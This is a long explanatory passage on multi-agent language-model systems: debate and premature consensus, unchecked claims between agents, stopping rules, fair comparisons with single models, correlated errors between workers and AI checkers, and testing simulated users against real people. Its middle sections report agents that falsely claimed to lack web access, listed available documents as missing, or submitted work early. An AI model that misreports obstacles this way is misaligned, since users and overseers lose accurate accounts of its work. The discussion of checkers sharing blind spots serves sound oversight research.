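This contrast is partly circular because the recovery row nearly restates the outcome. A debate that ends with the wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover from an error.

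Changes in the majority's answer avoid that problem because they don't depend on labels. The group ended with the right answer about 91% of the time when the initial majority was right, and about a third of the time when it was wrong. Models that were right but outnumbered failed to change the group's answer more than twice as often as they succeeded, so debate mostly preserved the majority's initial answer.

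Letting the models look up documents helped most, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Going from three models to seven made no significant difference, and neither did assigning them explicit roles. The models' stated confidence was not a reliable sign that they were right, as it rose even when they were wrong.

A program can also monitor the debate as it happens. The researchers trained one to predict premature consensus a round ahead from disagreements, changed answers and confidence, without reading the messages. It caught 69% of cases, and 60% of its warnings were right. In their introduction, the researchers describe the recall of such warnings as "very high", which is too generous because the program missed nearly a third of cases. It may still be useful if a warning only triggers another look at the evidence.

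### Claims that nobody checks

The models in that study were mostly small. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, tested some of the best current agents, running on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own documents, tools and passwords. In more than 2,500 runs, the researchers found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

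The design accounts for some of these failures, since an agent often couldn't open its partner's documents to check its partner's claims directly. But it could have asked for the relevant passage or tried a different source. In one case, an agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages from the command line. Once an agent had made a false claim of this kind, the whole team accepted it and stopped trying.

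The clearest sign in the log that a conversation has gone wrong is an agent stating that information is missing when no agent has asked for it. A legal agent did this when it listed an expert's report among the documents "not provided", although another agent in its directory had the report. Lead agents also submitted their work before colleagues had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. In both cases, the final document may look complete and suitably cautious.

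Whether agents contacted each other depended heavily on the wording of the task. They tended to ask for a document when the prompt named the agent that held it, and otherwise often carried on without it. Builders can reduce this problem by listing which agent holds which document. The researchers recommend building claim checks into the system instead of relying on agents to start them. For example, the program could refuse a factual claim that arrives without its source, or block submission while a request is still open.

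### Conversations with no task

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' testing, describes conversations between two copies of Opus 4 that had no task and almost no instructions. In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity, sometimes with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages.

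Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to reach from many different starting points. In automated safety tests, where the model had a task or a role rather than talking freely, about 13% of conversations also reached this state within 50 turns.

The transcripts alone can't establish what Claude prefers or whether it experiences anything, because a model that has learned from human writing about consciousness could produce the same words without experiencing anything. Anthropic reports that it didn't train the model to behave this way, and some readers may still take the transcripts as a sign of preferences or even experience.

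Feedback is a more ordinary explanation, and Luo and Laban suggest it as one possible cause of drift in general. Each reply becomes part of the text that shapes the next, so a slight tendency can build on itself. If every message were 10% more effusive than the one before, the 31st would be about 17 times as effusive as the first (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17). The endless thanks in *CAMEL* may have come from the same process. Feedback would explain why the conversations become so extreme, but why they settle on this theme presumably depends on the model's training.

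Replacing one of two copies of a model with a different model may not make their conversations more varied. Luo and Laban later compared conversations that used the same client description and concluded that these were most alike when one model played both sides, but their figures don't consistently show this. DeepSeek's conversations with itself had an average distance of 0.18 from each other. When GPT-4o-mini was the responder instead, the distance fell to 0.08, which means the conversations were more alike. The choice of responder seems to have mattered more than whether the two models matched. These clients had a problem to discuss, though, so the results may differ in free conversation.

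A builder can notice the fault without settling its cause. It appears in the log as several turns in a row of warm agreement, with no new fact, decision or change to the work.

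## Stopping the conversation and comparing the result with a single model

If two models keep agreeing while the work stays the same, the conversation should have ended several turns earlier. To prevent this, a builder has to decide in advance who can declare the work finished and what happens if nobody does.

### Who decides that the work is done

The model that did the work can declare it finished, and so can its partner, an external test or a person.

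Models tend to overrate their own work, and a partner often knows no more about the task. In *CAMEL*, for example, the stock trader approved a bot that couldn't run. Adding partners and waiting until they all agree doesn't solve this, because they can all agree on a wrong answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate 250 multiple-choice questions for three rounds. After debating, the copies unanimously chose a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately.

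An external test, such as the accountant's figures for 20 past orders, is more reliable but covers only what its author thought of. A person can also notice that she asked for the wrong thing, but checking takes up the time that the automated partner is supposed to save her.

It therefore makes sense to run the test when the agent reports that it has finished, and to ask the owner to look only at work that has passed. She can then spend her few minutes on what the test doesn't cover, such as whether the checkout page explains the new tax clearly.

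### Limits on a conversation that is getting nowhere

Some agents stop too early and others never stop. Cemri and colleagues found both faults in their logs. Repeating the prompt until a test passes largely prevents early stopping, but an agent that can't do the task will then keep trying until a limit stops it.

The useful number of attempts is often small. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of first attempts. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance, five attempts would succeed 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% of the time, and it would be worth continuing after three failures. But the same 40% could mean that the agent has an 80% chance per attempt on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half. After three failures, the probability that the task is one it can solve is then only

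0.5 × 0.2³ / (0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5) ≈ 0.8%,

and a fourth attempt would succeed about 0.6% of the time. Real tasks probably fall somewhere in between. A builder can find out where by checking how often third and fourth attempts have succeeded in past runs.

Extra attempts also make it more likely that a bad result will pass an imperfect test. If a test wrongly passes 2% of bad results, and these mistakes are independent, an agent that never gets the task right will still pass within 50 attempts about 64% of the time. The shop owner could guard against this by letting the agent test its formula on 15 of the 20 orders and keeping the other five for a final check.

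Limits on turns, time and money cap the loss, but they don't show whether the work is improving. The program can track improvement by counting, for example, the orders that still come out wrong. If the count goes 14, 9, 4, 4, 4, 4, the last three rounds brought no measurable improvement. The program should compare each round with the best result so far, because an agent may break a few things temporarily while it restructures the code.

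Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proposes halting a system when it retries and escalates too often for the number of stages in the task. Banu cites an experiment by Hao and colleagues in which failed runs on planning tasks averaged 9.4 routing decisions (choices about where to send the work next), compared with 7.3 for successful runs. Because these averages are close, a strict limit would probably also end some runs that were about to succeed, so I would treat a high count as a warning.

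The parts fit together like this:

1. Run the test after every round, including whenever the agent reports that it has finished.
2. If the work fails, return the failures to the agent and continue, unless it has used up its turns or budget or gone three rounds without a new best result.
3. If the work passes, run the held-back cases once. If it fails those, stop and tell the person, because sending them to the agent would use them up.
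4. If it passes those too, ask the person to accept the work.
5. If a limit ended the run, keep the best version and mark it as unfinished, with the reason.

Without the last step, an owner who comes back to an idle agent may assume that it succeeded.

### A fair comparison with one model

Even a conversation that stops at the right moment may do no better than one model working alone. *CAMEL* couldn't settle this, because it compared a long conversation with a single answer. A fair comparison has more parts:

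1. Give both sides the same tasks, brief, model and tools.
2. Before seeing any results, choose which resource to hold equal, such as tokens, money or time, and record the others.
3. Let the single model spend the whole amount. It can reason for longer, revise its work after each test, or write several answers and take the most common one.
4. Run each task several times, since the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next.
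5. Score the results with a check that neither side wrote or saw while working.
6. Count the time people spend writing the brief, answering questions, monitoring and repairing failures.

A single model can do worse than a debate when it gives one answer but better when it gives several and the majority answer is used. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed figures from Choi and colleagues on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote among the five agents' first answers, before any discussion, 74.7%. The benefit came from having five answers, and discussion reduced it.

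Five answers still use fewer tokens than a debate. Suppose three models debate for two rounds, with a prompt of 500 tokens and answers of 500 tokens each. The six calls use 6,000 tokens. In the second round each model also reads the other two answers, which adds 3 × 2 × 500 = 3,000 tokens, for a total of 9,000. Nine independent answers would use the same number, so the debate should have to beat a vote among nine.

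Resources rarely match exactly, so *PACE* includes a sensible rule for unequal comparisons. If the single model does at least as well with the same resources or fewer, the team has shown no benefit. If the team does better, that shows a benefit only when the single model had at least as many resources.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine published studies. They included 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and the study also reported the result of sampling several answers. In 53 of these, the sampled answers matched or beat the team. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this share may not hold for the wider literature.

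Counting human time can again change which option is better. Suppose a conversation succeeds 80% of the time and takes the shop owner 10 minutes to set up, while a single agent succeeds 75% of the time and takes her 4 minutes. If each failure takes another 40 minutes of her time, the conversation takes her 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 18 minutes on average and the single agent takes 4 + 0.25 × 40 = 14, so the single agent saves her more time even though it fails more often.

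### Where teams of agents helped

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on tasks that require tools. Their study has grown since it first appeared in December 2025. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a January blog post, describe 180 configurations, and the latest version has 260. Each configuration combines one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all now superseded, with one of six benchmarks and one of five architectures:

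- A single agent works alone.
- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Decentralised agents debate with each other.
- Centralised agents work under an orchestrator.
- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator, but the subagents can also talk to each other.

The table shows the single agent's average score and how much two kinds of team changed it, as a percentage of that score.

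| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

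The largest gain was in financial analysis, from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the largest loss was in crafting, from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

Judging by the logs, the results may differ so much because some tasks are easier to divide among agents than others. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news, another could read the company's official filings and a third could study its operations. The orchestrator then combined what they found. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. The orchestrated team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although looking up the recipe took one step and all three could already see the inventory.

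Kim and colleagues find three patterns in these results. Teams tend not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Coordination overhead does more harm on tasks with many tools. Errors spread further when no central agent checks the work.

The 45% threshold is the most useful of these for a builder, who can measure the single agent's score before building a team. It correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But each score came from only 20 tasks and could easily be off by 20 percentage points. A single agent could score above the threshold by luck, and a team without the same luck would then seem to make things worse. Some of the pattern may therefore be due to chance.

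The statistical support is also weaker than the researchers suggest. They call the ceiling their most robust finding because the single agent's score remains a significant predictor (p = 0.004) after a correction for having only six benchmarks. But that shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for teams. The term that measures whether extra agents help less when the single agent is strong weakens to p = 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the term for tools weakens to p = 0.205. The peer-reviewed version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle, which seems about right.

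It is also unclear how closely the budgets matched. The researchers report equal reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. But according to their appendix, a single agent could run 10 iterations, while three centralised subagents could run up to three each in each of five rounds, or 45 in total. Centralised teams also had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents, with nearly the same success rate, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. Under the rule from *PACE*, the teams' losses still count, because they lost despite having a larger budget. Their gain on financial analysis may partly reflect the extra work.

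### Other comparisons from 2026

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one model with teams of models on questions that required several facts in sequence. It held only the thinking tokens equal, meaning the text a model writes while reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. The single model did best, or was statistically tied with the best team, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

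They give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single model can read, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can lose information from C but can't add any, so an ideal reader of C never does worse than an ideal reader of M. Real models read long or cluttered texts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up there, because one agent can filter the material for another. The argument also stops applying when a partner brings in something new, for example by running the code.

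Their experiment also shows how hard it is to equalise budgets. Gemini 2.5 models working alone produced much less visible reasoning than their budget allowed. A team that called the same model several times produced more within the same nominal budget, which could easily be mistaken for a benefit of teamwork.

Splitting the information between agents should favour conversation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each of five agents only some of the clues to a question with four possible answers. Agents that talked were right 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote among agents that didn't, and used almost the same number of tokens. But random guessing would have scored 25%, and a single model with all the clues scored 92.5% with about a thirtieth of the tokens. Giving one model all the information is therefore much better where possible, at least with a model as small as the one tested.

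Coding agents seem to have similar trouble when they divide a job. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes the computer scientist Diyi Yang, whose group found that the best agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs. An AI user that only gives instructions, rather than sharing the work, might cause less disruption.

Some results favour teams. Among the nine studies in *PACE*, the one by Wunderlich and colleagues showed an average gain of 2 percentage points, though compute was not matched exactly on each question. When Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on web research, the best of four teams raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's score from 36% to 50% but GPT-5.2's only from 45% to 48%. This fits their threshold, although picking the best team after seeing the results exaggerates the gains. Their formula for choosing an architecture had correctly predicted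 the best one in 87% of held-out cases, but it predicted the hybrid team for all three newer models and was wrong each time.

### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues report error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised ones, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4% on average, so independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often. They report this ratio separately, as task-level amplification, and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The factor of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates, because even a team that failed every task would fail only 1 / 0.534 ≈ 1.9 times as often as a single agent.

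The larger factors are estimates, based on the tokens in the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They are difficult to interpret because independent agents have by far the highest factor, yet the study records no coordination failures for them, since they don't coordinate. The factor also didn't significantly predict performance by itself once the researchers controlled for other measures. A builder who wants to know how often a system will fail needs a different calculation.

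Suppose a task has n subtasks, each fails with probability p, the failures are independent, and any one of them spoils the result. The whole task then fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If three subtasks each fail 5% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%, or about 2.9 times the rate for one subtask. With n such subtasks, the ratio can't exceed n, because the chance that at least one fails can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances.

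Now add a checker that catches and repairs 70% of the errors and never spoils correct work. Each subtask fails 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5% of the time, and the whole task fails 1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4% of the time. (The resemblance to the factor of 4.4 is a coincidence.)

Assuming that subtasks fail independently does little harm here. If they tend to fail together, the failures are concentrated in fewer runs and the overall failure rate drops, to 5% at the extreme. Assuming that the checker is equally likely to catch any error is much more dangerous. Suppose the worker and the checker share a blind spot that accounts for 60% of the worker's errors, and the checker catches none of those. If it still catches 70% of the rest, it catches only 28% of all errors. The task then fails 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.72)³ ≈ 10.4% of the time, more than twice the rate the builder expected. If the checker shares all of the worker's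 blind spots, the rate returns to 14.3%.

A builder could easily miss this by measuring the 70% on errors planted for the purpose, or on another model's mistakes.

### How often models share blind spots

Different models make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other work. Also, an event that surprises everyone will make any group's errors look alike.

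The same thing happens with rough numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 models had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme cases. On one set of questions, combining all 15 models didn't reduce the typical error at all, though it would have fallen by a factor of √15 ≈ 3.9 if the models' errors had been independent.

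Choosing a checker from another developer may help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer or with the same architecture make more similar errors, though the study of small models found no clear difference within families. Both *Correlated Errors* and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors. A stronger checker therefore makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may match the worker's.

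Combining models that make less similar errors doesn't always improve results either. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed Llama with a model from another family, the correlation between their correct answers fell by 0.175, but a vote among them improved by only 0.3 percentage points. Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams of different models scored 12.6 points lower on average in web research than teams using only the stronger model.

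A builder who relies on a model as the checker should therefore collect mistakes by the same worker that a person or an external test found, and measure what share of them the checker catches. For the tax repair, the accountant's figures are the safer check because she didn't learn Norwegian tax rules from the same text as the two models.

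## Testing simulated users against real people

A simulated user is supposed to share people's faults, so it needs testing against real people, just as a checking model needs testing against mistakes that really happened.

Suppose the shop owner wants an assistant that handles returns. Before customers use it, she needs to know how often it gets a return right, and later whether a new version is better. Hiring people to play customers for every version would be slow and expensive. Replaying old conversations is cheap. However, a recorded "yes" or "that one" stops making sense when the new assistant asks a different question, as Luo and Gao (2026) point out in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, which describes practice at Meta. A simulated user can respond to whatever the assistant writes, as often as the developer likes.

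### How τ-bench works

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024. An agent deals with simulated customers of an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). Each task has four parts:

1. A hidden goal. The model playing the customer receives instructions that the agent can't see, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle.
2. A database of customers and their orders or reservations, which the agent can read and change with tools.
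3. A policy, which contains the company's rules for the agent.
4. A final-state check. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the single correct result. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts that the customer had to be told.

The check doesn't require a model to judge the outcome, but its result still depends on the simulated customer. A customer who forgets one of two items can make a good agent fail, and one who volunteers the order number can help a weak agent pass. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) adds that τ-bench's customer can't decline its goal, so the test can't detect when an agent drives customers away.

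### People in the simulator's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 paid participants play the customer on all 165 tasks, with three people per task. They also gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users, each running on a different model. The agent was always GPT-5.2. People and models filled in the same survey about how well the agent had done.

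The User-Sim Index scores how closely a simulated user matches real people, from 0 to 100, by averaging six components. The table shows these components for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index of the 31 simulated users, and for the people, whom the researchers compared with each other in three groups.

| Component | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 45.1 | 87.4 |
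| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Hedging, certainty, questions and pushback | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations and changes of approach | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Outcome calibration | How often the agent succeeds | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Rating agreement | Survey answers about the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six | 76.0 | 92.7 |

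The first four components measure behaviour, mostly by counting words and patterns in the customer's messages. If M is the simulator's figure for some habit and H is the human figure, the score for that habit is

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100.

For example, GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its turns, with phrases such as "I think" or "maybe", compared with 7.3% for people. Its hedging score is 2 × 7.3 / (14.6 + 7.3) × 100 = 66.7. A simulator that hedged half as often as people would get the same score, because the score measures the size of a difference but not its direction. Each component averages the scores of several such habits.

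For outcome calibration, the researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty. In each band they took the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people, then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. DeepSeek's average gap was 0.119, or about 12 percentage points, which becomes (1 − 0.119) × 100 = 88.1. Rating agreement works similarly, using the average distance between the simulator's survey answers and the people's. The index for DeepSeek is then

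(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0.

The components matter more than the total. Separate groups of people differed from each other by about 8 points on outcomes, so DeepSeek's 12-point gap is not far from the best that can be expected, but its style was nothing like a customer's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the smallest outcome gap of all 31 models, equal to the gap between groups of people, but its index was only 60.3, the fourth lowest. A developer who only needs a success rate and chooses a simulator by its index could therefore reject the best one for that purpose.

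### An easier kind of customer

Zhou and colleagues found that the simulated customers were generally too polite, too wordy and too willing to go along with the agent's mistakes. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs.

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, postcode and order number. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", which failed the identity check, then tried a username, and later answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, finished in three turns. It introduced itself in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, confirmed the order the agent found and thanked the agent.

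In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong airline reservation. The person replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. As the simulated user, GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right reservation, but told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one anyway.

An agent rarely has to ask these simulated customers for missing details, interpret their fragments or recover from their complaints. The tested agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode".

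Their explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't show which habits raise the success rate. Making a simulator sound more like a customer also doesn't necessarily make its results more accurate. The researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and get annoyed after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the model also hedged twice as often as people did, and its outcome gap grew from 18 to 29 points.

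The models also gave the agent higher survey ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 steps higher on a three-option scale, and its overall score was higher by 18% of the scale. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

People also disagreed with τ-bench's check. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden request passes the check but doesn't give the customer what they asked for. A customer may also not notice that the agent changed the wrong record. The survey therefore measures satisfaction better than correctness, and developers need to measure both.

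### How real were the people?

The participants had an assigned goal and no money at stake. Unlike a real customer, who knows which flight she wants, a participant can misread the instructions, which would make the agent fail more often than it would in practice. However, Zhou and colleagues used a model to remove conversations in which the participant had role-played badly or answered the survey carelessly. In a trial of 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If the rejected conversations tended to be the confused ones, the remaining participants were easier to serve than real customers. It is unclear which effect is larger.

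All the participants lived in the United States, and 89% mainly spoke English. The error-reaction component also counts annoyed words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made an error.

A 2025 audit by Zhu and colleagues found faults in the tasks and scoring of the version of τ-bench used here. People and models faced the same faulty tasks, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the exact success rates. The successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), separates what the customer wants from what the customer knows and doesn't know, and its developers revised the instructions after reviewing trial conversations.

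### Other comparisons with people

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks, using GPT-4o as the agent. The simulated customers were also more polite than the people in this study, with polite phrases in 39.2% of their messages compared with 19.9% of people's.

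The choice of simulator alone changed the agent's score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed both the agent and the simulator between two tests could easily mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

To choose 18 tasks for the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues ran each candidate task five times with a simulated customer and picked three from each level of success, from zero to five successful runs. They report that simulation underestimates the agent on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks with 60% success in simulation, the agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

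Task selection probably explains part of the first result. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. Some tasks are therefore in the hardest group by bad luck and would look easier in a new test, even with the same simulator. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging each task's difficulty over all their simulators.

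The differences between groups of people are more convincing. With three tasks at each level, the simulated success rate averages exactly 50%. Speakers of Standard American English had almost the same rate, 50.6%, but speakers of African American Vernacular English had only 39.4%, so the simulator overestimated their rate by nearly 11 points. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

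Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to see who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. In the human conversations, the customer was usually at fault, for example by misunderstanding something or doing only part of the task. Some of those mistakes may again come from role-playing. But a developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's tool calls and might never learn that customers misunderstand its questions.

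Both studies used paid role-players, so evidence from people with their own reasons for talking to a chatbot is especially useful. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects with simulated versions of the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while GPT and Gemma models playing users wrote between 309 and 2,102. The models also gave more positive feedback and disclosed more about their supposed lives. Seshadri and colleagues had found no such difference in length, perhaps because returning an order leaves a simulator less room to invent things than an open-ended chat.

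The excessive cooperation therefore doesn't seem to be a side effect of paying people to act. But the amount varies with the subject, so a simulator that works for one business needs to be tested again before another business uses it.

### Models trained to imitate users

If chat models are too helpful to play customers, one remedy is to train a model on what users write. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8B, a small model, on a large collection of real chatbot conversations. They trained it to predict the user's messages rather than the assistant's, which are the usual target.

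*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants scored substantially lower with UserLM than with prompted chat models, and takes this as a sign that cooperative simulators hide assistants' weaknesses. The scores may instead be lower because UserLM often doesn't tell the assistant what the task is. Its User-Sim Index was only 62.0, and it sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent, an example of echoing. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent did worse with all four specialised simulators than with people, which they attribute to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions.

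Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. They gave each simulator 2,000 goals taken from real conversations. They counted a simulated conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the goal's details, ended properly, avoided obvious faults such as copying the instructions, and passed as human-written on at least one of three programs that detect machine-written text. The table shows some of their results, including those for their own model, UserLM-2.0.

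| Who played the user | Details conveyed | Passed as human | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real people | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

Prompted models stayed on task but didn't sound like people, and the earlier trained models had the opposite problem. UserLM-8B left out over a third of the task details on average, so an assistant could fail simply because the simulated user hadn't asked for the right thing.

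UserLM-2.0 began with the same kind of training. Gul and colleagues then rewarded it for conveying the task and for writing messages that a detector classified as human, and they retrained the detector every 25 steps. With a fixed detector, the simulator converged on a narrow range of message lengths that passed as human, but other detectors still identified its messages as machine-written. Simulators rewarded for naturalness by a chat model passed as human 14.0% or 24.5% of the time, depending on the judging method, compared with 42.0% for one with no reward for naturalness.

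The 71.8% pass rate makes UserLM-2.0 look more human than it is, because passing required fooling only one detector. The strictest detector, which was trained on UserLM-2.0's conversations, rated them 9.4% likely to be human on average, compared with 96.4% for real conversations. On goals with seven parts, only 12.6% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid. It was also trained only on chats, where users don't inspect files or check an agent's actions, so people would need more evidence before using it to test a coding agent.

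*MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies similar training to Chinese conversations, including medical, legal and customer-service ones. It first corrects the description of each user by simulating the conversation and comparing it with the real one. This step could also help prompted simulators.

Choosing the strongest available assistant is not a reliable alternative. In Zhou and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an index of 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored slightly below Claude 3 Haiku. Only the GPT models tended to become better simulated users as they became better assistants. Stronger assistants may fail to be better simulated users because developers train them to write complete and considerate messages, which most customers don't write.

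### When a simulator is accurate enough

A simulator can misjudge how good each system is and still rank the systems correctly. *AutoSim* (2026) tested this with conversational search, where a system finds passages that answer a user's questions. The simulator judged which passages were relevant, and the resulting ranking of search systems was compared with one from NIST, the American standards institute, in three yearly tests. Agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.66, 0.91 and 0.91. If there are no ties, this means that about 83%, 96% and 96% of pairs of systems were in the same order in both rankings.

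In the same work, a prompted simulator found a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where real users had found none, so it made search look more effective than it was. Training the simulator on real users' behaviour gave a better estimate. The rankings of search systems, however, stayed accurate even without a description of the user, which suggests that ranking depends more on the simulator judging passages well than on it sounding human.

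Training can also improve simulators' ratings. *SimulatorArena*, a 2025 study, collected 909 conversations in which people worked with assistants on maths or documents, along with those people's ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that its trained simulators' ratings of these conversations correlated better with the human ratings than prompted models' ratings did.

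Developers can reasonably use a simulator to compare many versions of an assistant and narrow them down to two or three, but a claim that the assistant will satisfy 78% of customers needs evidence from real customers.

### Can the measures detect a bad simulator?

A high score is reassuring only if a bad simulator would have scored lower. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by deliberately planting ten faults in simulators, such as changing the user's goal, stopping too early, favouring one agent and approving broken work. Three earlier sets of measures detected only five or six of the faults. Their combined scores were higher for simulators that approved broken work than for normal ones.

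The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index also did badly at telling groups of normal simulated users from groups of faulty ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.55 when the faulty users approved broken work and 0.61 when they revealed everything at once. The second result is surprising because the index has a component for that habit.

The new measures detected all ten faults, but the same researchers chose both the faults and the measures, and one significant drop on any measure counted as detection. The new measures of group behaviour did no better than guessing at spotting a mixed group in which half of the simulated users approved broken work. A simulator can also match the average length of real conversations and still be faulty. Stopping too early raised some scores, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real users and cutting it short made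 it look more realistic.

### A validation procedure

The studies suggest the following procedure for a new simulated user:

1. Write down the decision it will support. Choosing between two assistants requires the right order, and predicting how many returns will succeed requires the right rate.
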